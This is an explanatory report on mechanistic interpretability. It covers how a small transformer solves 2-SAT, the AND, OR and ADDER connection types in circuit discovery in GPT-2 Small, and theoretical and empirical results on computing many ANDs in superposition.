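The parts of a language model do many jobs besides logic, so any logical computation is hard to explain completely. A small network trained on a single logical task offers a better chance. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to check whether a Boolean formula can be true, then tried to explain everything that determines its answer. They published a first version in 2024 as *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*.

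### The 2-SAT problem

A literal is a variable or its negation. A 2-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of two literals. The question is whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. Here is a small example:

(A or B) and (¬A or B) and (¬B or C)

The first two clauses together require B to be true, whatever A is, and the third then requires C to be true. Setting B and C to true therefore satisfies the formula. Adding a fourth clause, (¬B or ¬C), makes it unsatisfiable.

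The simplest method is to list every assignment and check each one. Five variables have 2⁵ = 32 assignments, so a formula with ten clauses needs at most 320 clause checks. But each extra variable doubles the list, so it has more than a million entries with 20 variables and about 10¹⁵ with 50.

A faster method treats each clause as a pair of implications. "A or B" means that if A is false then B is true, and if B is false then A is true. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* that a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, being true implies that it is false and being false implies that it is true. In the four-clause example, if B is true then C is true, which makes B false. If B is false then A is true, which makes B true. A formula with 50 variables and 100 clauses has only 200 implications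 to follow.

### How the model finds its answer

Each input contains ten clauses over up to five variables, written in a fixed format that ends with a colon. An input might begin "(x₀x₁)(x₁¬x₂)". After the colon, the model predicts "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. The input has no symbol for AND or OR, because the brackets imply both. A negated variable such as ¬x₂ is a single token.

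Palumbo and colleagues trained the model on 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, and it classified 99.76% of new ones correctly. It can't have memorised the answers, because a formula's ten clauses contain 20 literals with ten options each, which allows up to 10²⁰ different inputs.

The first layer has one attention head, which groups the literals into clauses. At the second literal in each clause, the head attends mainly to that literal and the one before it, so the vector at that position comes to represent the whole clause. Chen and colleagues saw information gather similarly at the ends of clauses in Qwen3 and other language models.

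In the second layer, four heads at the final colon read mostly from these positions and combine the clauses into one vector. The MLP layer then evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push towards "satisfiable". Each neuron responds most to formulas satisfied by one or a few particular assignments.

The attention output lowers the score for "satisfiable" by up to about 6, so the model answers "unsatisfiable" unless the neurons outweigh this. Each neuron raises the score by at least 2.9 times its activation, so an activation slightly above 2 in any one neuron is enough. The last step thus resembles an OR over the neurons, just as a formula is satisfiable if at least one assignment works.

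A neuron can check an assignment by detecting clauses that the assignment makes false. For example, the assignment in which all five variables are false makes (x₀ or x₁) false but (x₀ or ¬x₁) true. Suppose a neuron's total starts at 1 and each false clause subtracts 2. The total is 1 if the formula has no false clause and −1 or less otherwise, so the neuron is active only if the assignment satisfies the formula. This is the threshold gate from the start of the report, applied to ten clauses at once.

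Palumbo and colleagues show that suitable weights could implement this check exactly. The trained weights only approximate it. For each of the 34 neurons, the researchers found a formula that should have activated the neuron but did not do so strongly enough.

### Two descriptions of each neuron

The researchers counted a neuron as active when its activation was above 0.5, and they wrote two descriptions of when each neuron is active. The simple description lists the assignments for which the neuron's average activation is above 0.5. The fuller one comes from a decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions about which assignments satisfy the formula. In the table, TFFFF means that x₀ is true and the other four variables are false.

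| Neuron | Simple description: active if the formula is true under | Fuller description: active if the formula is true under |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 185 | FFFTT | FFFTT |
| 10 | TFFFF, TFTFF or TTFFF | TFFFF |
| 29 | FTTFF | FTTFF, but not FFFFT or TTTTT |
| 36 | TTFFF | TTFFF, but not FTFTF |
| 150 | FTFTF | FTFTF, but not TTFFF |

Neuron 10 shows a weakness of using averages. Its three assignments differ in only one or two variables, so a formula that is true under one is often true under the others. The neuron may respond only to TFFFF and still have a high average for all three.

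The simple descriptions together cover all 32 assignments, so they form a correct 2-SAT program. The fuller descriptions predict the neurons' activity better but make a worse program. If TTFFF and FTFTF are the only assignments that satisfy a formula, then according to the fuller descriptions no neuron should fire, including 36 and 150, and the program would wrongly answer "unsatisfiable".

### The axioms and the scores

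Palumbo and colleagues propose axioms that any such account of a network should satisfy. The account must divide into stages that match the network's, with a way to translate the network's vectors into symbols and back. Here the stages are the clauses, the active neurons and the answer. To translate a vector into a clause, the researchers find the clause whose typical vector is most similar to it.

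Four axioms can be tested on a sample of inputs. Two of the tests compare the account's symbols with the network's values at each stage. The other two put the account's values into the network and check whether its answer changes. In each pair, one test runs the account from the beginning and the other takes a single stage on its own. The table shows how often the tests failed with the fuller neuron descriptions. Each figure is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

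| Test | Clauses (%) | Neurons (%) | Answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same values, account run from the beginning | 0.004 | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| Same values, single stage | 0.004 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| Same answer after replacing all stages so far | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Same answer after replacing a single stage | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The evidence for the clause stage is very strong. A test that ignored the order of the literals within a clause found no mismatch on 80,000 formulas. A version that required the right order failed on about 85% of formulas, but a 2-SAT solver doesn't need the order, since "A or B" is equivalent to "B or A".

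Running the account from the beginning matters because errors can build up across stages. When the researchers randomly replaced 1% of the clauses in their account, the results of the single-stage tests of the neurons and the answer didn't change. But in the tests run from the beginning, failures at the answer stage rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

The pattern of active neurons predicted from the simple descriptions was wrong for 30.9% of formulas, yet replacing the neurons' values with the predicted ones changed the answer in only 0.3% of cases. The low rate of changed answers is little evidence of what each neuron detects. A description in which all 34 neurons became active for every satisfiable formula would do about as well, because any strongly active neuron produces the right answer. Agreement on the final answer is also little evidence of the model's method. The model is right 99.76% of the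 time, so any correct 2-SAT program would agree with it that often, including one that followed implications.

The case that this network lists assignments therefore depends mainly on how well the descriptions predict the neurons. The fuller descriptions fail on 18.2% of formulas, but a prediction counts as a match only if it is right for all 34 neurons. If errors were independent, each neuron's description would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time. However, half of the test formulas are unsatisfiable, and for these the prediction is simply that every neuron is inactive. If nearly all the failures were on satisfiable formulas, the fuller descriptions would get the whole pattern right for about 64% of those formulas, and the simple ones for about 38%.

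The final step is also a less exact OR than the account suggests. It is a weighted sum that behaves like an OR on most formulas, but it sometimes needs several moderately active neurons to reach "satisfiable". A neuron counts as active from 0.5, but an activation of 0.5 may add only about 1.5 to a score that attention has lowered by several points. When Palumbo and colleagues put predicted values into the network, they set each active neuron to 2. Without this increase, the answer changed for 24.9% of formulas with the fuller descriptions and 13.5% with the simple ones.

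### A transformer built to search

Listing the possible assignments suits a network that must answer without writing out intermediate steps, because its neurons can check many assignments in parallel. But with one neuron per assignment, the 512 neurons in this MLP layer could handle at most nine variables. A transformer can handle larger problems if it writes out intermediate steps.

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* that a transformer can solve 3-SAT, in which each clause has three literals. No known method solves every 3-SAT problem efficiently. For any chosen limit on the number of variables and clauses, they show how to set the weights of a seven-layer transformer with five attention heads per layer so that it always gives the right answer. The transformer assumes a value for a variable, writes down what follows, and backtracks when it reaches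 a contradiction.

The model checks all the clauses in parallel at each step. It represents a clause as a list of 0s and 1s, with one place for each possible literal, and makes a similar list of the literals that are not yet false. Multiplying the two lists place by place and adding the results gives the number of literals in the clause that could still be true. For (A or B or ¬C), with A false and C true, the total is 1, so B must be true. If the total is 0, every literal in the clause is false, which is a contradiction.

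The model may need to write up to p·2ᵖ⁺¹ tokens for a formula with p variables, or about 42 million for 20 variables. In tests, the number stayed below 8p·2^(0.08p), which is about 485 for 20 variables, because deduction removed most of the search. The version that Pan and colleagues built from code solved every formula in 51 test sets, each with 2,000 formulas of 4 to 20 variables.

A proof that suitable weights for this method exist does not show that training will find them. Pan and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on 500,000 formulas with the steps written out. The models answered correctly more than 99% of the time on new formulas with the same numbers of variables as the training formulas, but their accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The network that Palumbo and colleagues trained provides evidence of what training finds in only one small case.

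### From formulas to ordinary text

The 2-SAT network shows that training can produce neurons that compute the results of AND and OR, and that researchers can describe much of what these neurons do. It provides little evidence about how a model represents the words "and" and "or", because every clause is an OR and every formula is an AND, so the network never has to distinguish them. The network also cannot state a rule in words, because its vocabulary contains only literals, punctuation and the two answers.

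Models trained on ordinary text may solve the same problem differently. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested language models on pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that differ by one small edit. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed well on 2-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables. A formula with 50 variables has about 10¹⁵ possible assignments, too many for the model to list, so it must have used another method, at least on the larger formulas.

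Many weaker language models answer "satisfiable" too readily. In tests by Es-sebbani and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct called 88% of unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. The small network's design would suggest the opposite mistake, because the network needs active neurons to answer "satisfiable". Clauses are also harder to find in ordinary text than in the small network's input, where they always appear at the same positions. When the researchers turned each clause into a short story about spies, a heist or a detective, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points.

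The three-layer model that Hong and colleagues trained from scratch took its steps in a different order from a language model solving the same kind of problem. The 2-SAT network is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses about larger models. To test one, a researcher could give a language model formulas with five variables, require an immediate answer, and check whether any of its neurons respond to particular assignments.

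## AND-like and OR-like connections between a model's parts

The parts of a language model can combine in AND-like or OR-like ways even when the prompt has nothing to do with logic, as the attention head and the neuron do in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Hang Chen and colleagues sort these combinations into types and argue that the usual methods for finding circuits miss one type. Their argument also applies to circuits for logical words, since researchers find those circuits with similar methods.

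### AND, OR and ADDER connections

A connection runs from one part of the model, the sender, to a later part, the receiver. Chen and colleagues consider a receiver with several senders and ask how much it still affects the output when some of them are switched off:

- **AND:** the receiver has an effect only if all its senders are intact.
- **OR:** the receiver has its full effect as long as at least one sender is intact.
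- **ADDER:** each sender makes its own contribution, so the effect shrinks with every sender removed.

An ADDER connection is a sum of contributions. It is unrelated to the binary adder in a computer, which adds numbers digit by digit, carrying where needed.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the types with a tiny transformer whose two heads each output a constant. The constants are 1 and 1 for AND and OR, and 1 and 1.5 for ADDER. The receiver adds the two outputs to get x and then applies a simple function, in which ReLU turns negative numbers into 0:

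- AND: ReLU(x − 1)
- OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)
- ADDER: ReLU(x)

| Sender 1 | Sender 2 | AND | OR | ADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intact | intact | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| intact | removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| removed | intact | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts with both senders clean (the top row) and corrupts one at a time. It finds both senders of the AND, because corrupting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. It misses both senders of the OR, because the sender that is still clean keeps the output at 1.

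Denoising starts in the bottom row and restores one sender at a time. Restoring one sender of the AND leaves the output at 0 because the other is still corrupted, while restoring either sender of the OR raises the output to 1. Denoising therefore finds both senders of the OR and neither sender of the AND. Noising and denoising both find the ADDER's senders.

Heimersheim and Nanda had described this contrast between AND and OR. Chen and colleagues add the ADDER type and use the contrast to sort the connections in a real model.

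### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

Their main test case is a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 Small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

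Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads that picks out the name that appears only once. It has three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and register the repetition. Induction heads do the same job with the help of previous-token heads, which copy "John" to the word after it.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry this information to the last position, where it makes later heads attend less to "John".
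3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its score.

If the circuit relies on repetition, a second "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a mention of "John" instead had no such effect.

The model suppresses names in two ways. The S-inhibition heads change where later heads attend, while two "negative name-mover" heads directly lower the score of the name they attend to. One of these two, L10H7, also lowers the score of "true" in Saraipour and Zhang's opposite task, so its suppression is not specific to negation.

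When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They called eight of these "backup name-mover heads", and suspect that backups develop because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads as OR-like, but note that they usually compensate only in part. In one study, backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution.

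The MLP layers are also partly interchangeable. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues switched off any single MLP layer after the first, but it failed when they switched off all of those layers together. Testing only one layer at a time would have suggested that these layers hardly mattered.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is switched off. The indirect-object circuit reached 87% of the model's normal logit difference.

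A faithfulness test cannot show that a circuit is missing a backup route. If a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by switching off the same parts in the circuit and in the whole model and comparing the results. Switching off the circuit's only route stops the circuit from producing the answer, while the whole model still works.

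A circuit is complete in this sense only if it and the model agree whichever parts are switched off. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. They found no serious gap when they switched off random subsets or whole families of heads. But a targeted search found subsets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. The circuit is therefore fairly faithful but not complete.

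Chen and colleagues measure completeness differently. They remove the circuit from the model and see how badly the rest performs. This needs no sampling of subsets, and its results varied much less between runs. But it asks a different question, because removing one sender is enough to break an AND. The smallest circuits that do best on each measure contain different connections:

| Type | Needed for faithfulness | Needed for completeness |
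| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | All senders | Any one sender |
| OR | Any one sender | All senders |
| ADDER | All senders | All senders |

A circuit can therefore count as complete while leaving out most of the senders of an AND. To list every part that matters, a researcher needs a circuit that scores well on both measures. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* warns that formal versions of such criteria can give counterintuitive results even when the idea behind them is reasonable.

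### Searching in both directions

Most automated searches use noising. Chen and colleagues tested three:

- ACDC, the method introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output. It removes one connection at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each connection while all the others stay intact.
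- Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep.

When two senders form an OR, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the removal has no effect. It then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which sender remains. Edge Pruning also tends to keep one, depending on its random starting values, while EAP misses both.

Chen and colleagues propose running each search with both noising and denoising, then comparing the two circuits. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

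This rule mislabels some connections when the search is ACDC. Chen and colleagues themselves report that a denoising search with ACDC finds only one of the two senders of an AND. Noising finds both, so the sender that appears in both circuits is labeled ADDER and the other is labeled AND. For an OR, noising finds one sender and denoising finds both, so one is labeled ADDER and the other OR.

### What the combined method found in GPT-2 Small

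To check the labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND connections, removing two changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For OR connections, removing one changed them little. For ADDER connections, removing two changed them much more than removing one.

Part of this result follows from how the connections were chosen. An OR connection is by definition one that noising did not find, so removing it alone should have little effect. The difference between AND and ADDER is better evidence, because the search assigned those labels without ever removing two connections together.

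The combined method also produced circuits that varied less from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds, compared the resulting circuits in pairs, and counted the connections that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. The table shows how many fewer of these differences the combined method produced than noising alone on the indirect-object task.

| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
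| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

This pattern fits the theory. Edge Pruning and ACDC keep an arbitrary sender from each OR, so their randomness can fall further than that of EAP, which misses those senders every time. But the figures measure only the reduction, so we can't tell how much randomness is left.

Circuits can be consistent across examples without being complete. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used edge attribution patching on six tasks and seven models and found that circuits for different examples of the same task shared many of their components. But a noising search that always missed the same backup components would also produce consistent circuits.

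The combined method's circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and both were more faithful than those from denoising alone. The exception was EAP, where noising alone did much worse. The theory predicts little gain for the other two searches, since one sender from each OR is already enough for faithfulness. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference in faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. The better evidence for the combined method is that, on the indirect-object task and two others, removing its circuits damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size.

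### Which parts the connections join

Chen and colleagues also compared the connections that ACDC found with the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. AND connections mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, the name-mover heads depended on both S-inhibition heads and induction heads. OR connections nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that fed one S-inhibition head. ADDER connections often involved MLP layers, tended to span more layers, and contributed the most to the output.

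Heads with the same role can plausibly replace each other, but the evidence is a visual comparison for one task, one model and one search method. One of the main examples is also doubtful. Chen and colleagues report that induction heads need input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. In their example of a corrupted prompt, "Alice" replaces the second "John", so patching has no effect at earlier positions, where the original and corrupted prompts are identical. But Wang and colleagues' previous-token heads act at one of those positions, just after the first "John". With that corrupted prompt, any effect of these heads must come from a later position, so it would not confirm the step that Wang and colleagues describe.

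The name-mover heads and their backups are another difficult case. Chen and colleagues find that the three name-mover heads join in an ADDER at the output, although Wang and colleagues found that other heads take over when all three are switched off. The two results are compatible because removing only the connection from a name-mover head to the output leaves its signal available to the rest of the model, so it doesn't trigger the later backup heads. A search over single connections can therefore miss backups that switching off whole heads would reveal.

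### What the labels depend on

The label of a connection also depends on which prompt counts as clean. Suppose a receiver favours "dog" over "frog" only if both its senders have their values from the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". If that prompt is clean, the connection is an AND. If the "indeed" prompt is clean, the same connection is an OR, because the receiver favours the clean answer, "frog", if at least one sender has its value from that prompt. This is one of De Morgan's laws, and under the combined method, swapping the two prompts swaps all the AND and OR labels. The choice of clean prompt is more natural in the indirect-object task, because the version with "Alice" has no single right answer.

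The numbers of AND and OR connections are also poor evidence about the model. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will contain extra ADDER connections that look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two circuits at about the same size, but this makes the numbers of AND and OR connections about equal whatever the model does. For example, if both circuits contain 100 connections and share 40, there must be 60 AND and 60 OR connections. The share of ADDER connections depends on the search method, since ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three types while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER connections.

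*CLUE* (2025), a later use of the framework, turns circuits into Boolean formulas to decide which parts to change when training a model to forget something. It deliberately relabels an ADDER as an OR if the model should lose the ability and as an AND if the model should keep it. This is reasonable for that purpose, since all the contributions must be removed in the first case and kept in the second, but the formula then describes the training goal as well as the model's mechanism.

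Chen and colleagues acknowledge that XOR does not fit the scheme. If a receiver is active when exactly one of its senders is intact, changing either sender alone has an effect in both directions, so the combined method would label the connection ADDER.

Four runs of the model would avoid forcing each pair of senders into one of three types. A researcher could measure the output with both senders intact, with each one removed, and with both removed, and then calculate

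interaction = (both intact) − (only sender 1 intact) − (only sender 2 intact) + (both removed)

In the toy model, this interaction is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER, and it would be −2 for XOR. It is four times the coefficient of the product ab in the earlier formula for Boolean functions. It can also measure partial backups. Suppose one head contributes 2 to the logit difference, and a second head contributes 1.4 only when the first is missing. The interaction is then 2 − 2 − 1.4 + 0 = −1.4, compared with −2 for a perfect backup. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 4,950 for only 100 connections.

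### Circuits for logical words

A strong effect in a one-directional search is still good evidence that a part matters for the chosen prompts. A weak effect is much poorer evidence that it does not. The direction of patching determines what a search is likely to miss, and this affects several of the studies of logical words:

- Zhou and colleagues patched attention layers by noising, so their evidence for the layers around 14 stands, but they could have missed layers that back each other up.
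- The PropLogic-MI experiments used denoising at single token positions, so they could have missed positions that matter only in combination.
- Hong and colleagues' test of the 13 heads in Gemma-2-9B measures faithfulness. When they also froze one of the four families, no head outside the circuit could take over, so the drop does not show that the whole model needs that family.

Hong and colleagues also found that patching MLP layers had relatively little effect. The indirect-object task shows that this is weak evidence if they patched the layers one at a time.

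A more complete circuit for logical words may not show where training would change the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same framework to Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks that included expressions such as "(True AND True) OR False". The circuits changed during fine-tuning, especially in the attention layers. On an arithmetic task, training only the 800 components in Mistral's circuit worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. Larger circuits did beat random choices. The study tracks how the circuits change but does not explain how they evaluate "AND" or "OR".

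A researcher could test for an interaction between the two logical-operator heads in Gemma-2-27B, L23H13 and L23H31, by patching each head separately and then both together, using Hong and colleagues' prompts. If patching both shifts the preference between the two premises by much more than the sum of the separate shifts, the heads can compensate for each other. If the shift is about as large as from patching either one, both heads are necessary to carry the operator.

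## How one layer of neurons can compute many ANDs at once

A network can compute many ANDs without a separate neuron for each by spreading each AND over many neurons and using each neuron for many ANDs. This is called computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies it through the universal-AND problem, which is to compute the AND of every pair of m true/false inputs. With 100 inputs, there are 4,950 pairs.

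The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair of inputs. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so 4,950 neurons can compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs exactly. Hänni and colleagues prove that a large network can compute all the pairwise ANDs with far fewer neurons if only a few inputs are ever 1 at the same time.

### Sharing neurons between pairs

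In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1. When at least two of its inputs are on, the neuron is active and outputs the number that are on minus 1. A single active neuron doesn't show which inputs are on, so the readout for A AND B averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

A small example has eight inputs, A to H, and 28 pairs but only 14 neurons. Each neuron reads four inputs, and hand-picked subsets replace the random ones to keep the numbers simple:

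ABCD, ABEF, ABGH, ACEG, ACFH, ADEH, ADFG, BCEH, BCFG, BDEG, BDFH, CDEF, CDGH, EFGH

Every pair appears in exactly three subsets. For A and B, these are ABCD, ABEF and ABGH.

| Inputs that are on | ABCD | ABEF | ABGH | Average | Correct value of A AND B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| A, C, E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
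| A, C, E, G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When only A and C are on, the neuron ABCD is active because it reads both, so the average is 0.33 instead of 0. A threshold of 0.5 still gives the right answer. If E is also on, ABEF becomes active too, the average rises to 0.67, and the same threshold gives the wrong answer.

Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes this, and the 14 neurons then compute all 28 ANDs correctly whenever at most three inputs are on. No threshold works when four inputs can be on, because with A, C, E and G on, the average for A AND B is 1, the same as when only A and B are on.

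Larger networks can tolerate more error. If 1,000 neurons each read a random tenth of 100 inputs, two inputs share about 10 neurons. A third input reaches only about one of those 10, so it changes their average by about 0.1. But if half of the inputs were on, nearly every neuron would always be active and the averages would be useless.

Random wiring also serves some pairs badly. In this network, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs would share three neurons or fewer. To guarantee a small error for every pair, Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each of the d neurons with probability

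p = log²m / √d

Any two inputs then share about log⁴m neurons, so it is very unlikely that any pair shares too few. A third input connects to only a fraction p of those shared neurons, and p shrinks as the layer gets wider. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on how many inputs are on, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, while the number of pairs grows roughly as m².

This result assumes that each input arrives separately. In a language model, the inputs to an MLP layer may already be in superposition in the residual stream. The layer then receives only approximate copies of them, and the required width rises to about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

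Hänni and colleagues also require a weighted sum to come within a small error of a feature's correct value, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. This is stricter than requiring that a linear probe can detect the feature, because a probe only has to put true and false cases on different sides of a threshold, and the gap can be tiny. They prove that probes can detect each of two features perfectly even when no MLP layer could make their AND linearly separable. So successful probes for A and for B are not enough to show that the next layer could compute A AND B.

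### Deeper circuits and error correction

If a layer makes every pairwise AND readable, later layers can also compute the other two-input operators, since each is a weighted sum of the inputs x and y, their AND, and a constant. This requires x and y to still be available, as they can be in a residual stream.

The same design can compute ANDs of three inputs with a bias of −2, or of n inputs with a bias of −(n − 1). Since every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs, one layer could compute a circuit with several steps. But the width the layer needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

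Using separate layers for each step is cheaper, but the errors of one layer then become part of the next layer's input and can grow quickly. Hänni and colleagues therefore put a correction layer after each computing layer. The basic idea is rounding, which two ReLU neurons can do:

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This turns any x up to 0.25 into 0 and any x of 0.75 or more into 1. Logic gates in a computer clean up noisy voltages in a similar way. A correction layer has fewer neurons than features, so it cannot round each feature separately. Instead, it rounds random combinations of features and uses the results to rebuild a cleaner version of all of them.

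With this correction, a network can imitate a Boolean circuit that has m values at each step, provided that at most s of them are true at the same time. It needs about m^(2/3)·s² neurons per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and two layers per step. The number of steps can be any polynomial in m. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the allowed inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues note in their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

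GPT-2 Small may correct errors in its internal vectors. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that small changes to these vectors barely affect the model's output, which could mean that later layers remove the changes. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a network could be insensitive to small changes for other reasons.

### Lower and upper bounds

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how few neurons can compute k ANDs. They consider a single network design whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of k ANDs, in any order, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

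The simplest version of the proof counts the ways to order the pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs. There are 4,950! orders, and each needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(4,950!) bits, or about 53,600. One square matrix of 8-bit weights would need 82 neurons to hold that much.

To compute k features of this kind, the weights generally need on the order of k log k bits. If the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, this requires at least about √(k log k) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n such features. A similar bound holds even if the network makes some errors. Storing k features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, and about log k can be enough.

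Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit, with about √k·log k neurons. Its answers are exact, so errors don't build up when its layers are chained. The basic version allows two inputs to be on at once, and allowing v inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For inputs that affect only a few outputs, the network sends the inputs of each AND to a group of neurons assigned to that AND's output, and these groups overlap. Adler and others later found the same kind of routing in small trained networks.

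Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound does not conflict with the √m neurons that Hänni and colleagues need for superposed inputs, because the two results concern different tasks. For all pairs of m inputs, k is about m²/2, so √k is about 0.7m, which is much larger than √m. But the universal-AND network computes one fixed set of outputs and does not have to be adjustable. Its neuron count also leaves out the readout. For 100 inputs, something still has to specify 4,950 different averages, and in a language model the weights of later layers would do that.

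These bounds describe how the required number of neurons grows, and some are useless at practical sizes. When the inputs arrive separately, the universal-AND theorem requires a number of neurons proportional to log⁸m. Shi and colleagues calculate that this is about 25 billion for a million inputs, using logarithms to base 2. For 100 inputs it is about 3.8 million, compared with 4,950 if each pair has its own neuron. Even ignoring constant factors and the error tolerance, the formula gives fewer neurons than pairs only above about 112,000 inputs. Smaller networks can still share neurons, as the 14-neuron example does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will need fewer neurons than pairs.

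### What trained networks learn

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons on the universal-AND problem to test whether training finds such a construction. The network received 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and a linear readout after the neurons had to give the AND of every pair. The inputs were not in superposition, so the number of neurons was the main constraint.

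Every neuron in the trained network was connected to every input, with weights close to one of two values. Typically, about three quarters of a neuron's weights were near 0.1 and the rest near −0.25. This differs from the sparse wiring that Hänni and colleagues had proposed, in which most weights are zero.

For any pair of inputs x and y, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their weights for x and y. The table gives their outputs when the bias is 0.05 and all other inputs are off.

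| x | y | Weights +, + | Weights +, − | Weights −, + | Weights −, − |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. Other weighted sums of the same columns give any other two-input operator. Additional active inputs add noise to each neuron's output, but most of it cancels because the readout averages over many neurons.

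The sparse construction reads A AND B only from neurons connected to both inputs, whereas the trained network uses all 1,000 neurons for every pair. Newgas estimates that quadrupling the number of neurons cuts the variance of the error to a quarter in the dense circuit, but only to half in the sparse one. Newgas did not prove the approximations behind this estimate. The comparison is also only rough for a network of this size, because the formula for the connection probability p gives 0.67 with natural logarithms and more than 1 with base 2, so the sparse construction would not be sparse.

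The network used the dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to use one per pair. Part of the reason may be weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that favours spreading a computation over many small ones. The circuit depended on sparse inputs. Once about 10 of the 100 inputs were on, training began to favour cruder solutions, especially when the network had few neurons. One of these added roughly 0.4 to the output for each active input in the pair, so it summed the inputs instead of computing their AND.

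A dense circuit like this would be hard to find by ablation, because switching off one neuron would slightly disturb all 4,950 outputs without seriously damaging any of them.

Other training setups lead to different circuits. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The first network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later work traced its advantage to an extra linear term in the task. Without that term, a network trained to minimise squared error computed ReLU for half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When researchers instead raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network learned to share neurons between inputs, with each input using 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 inputs.

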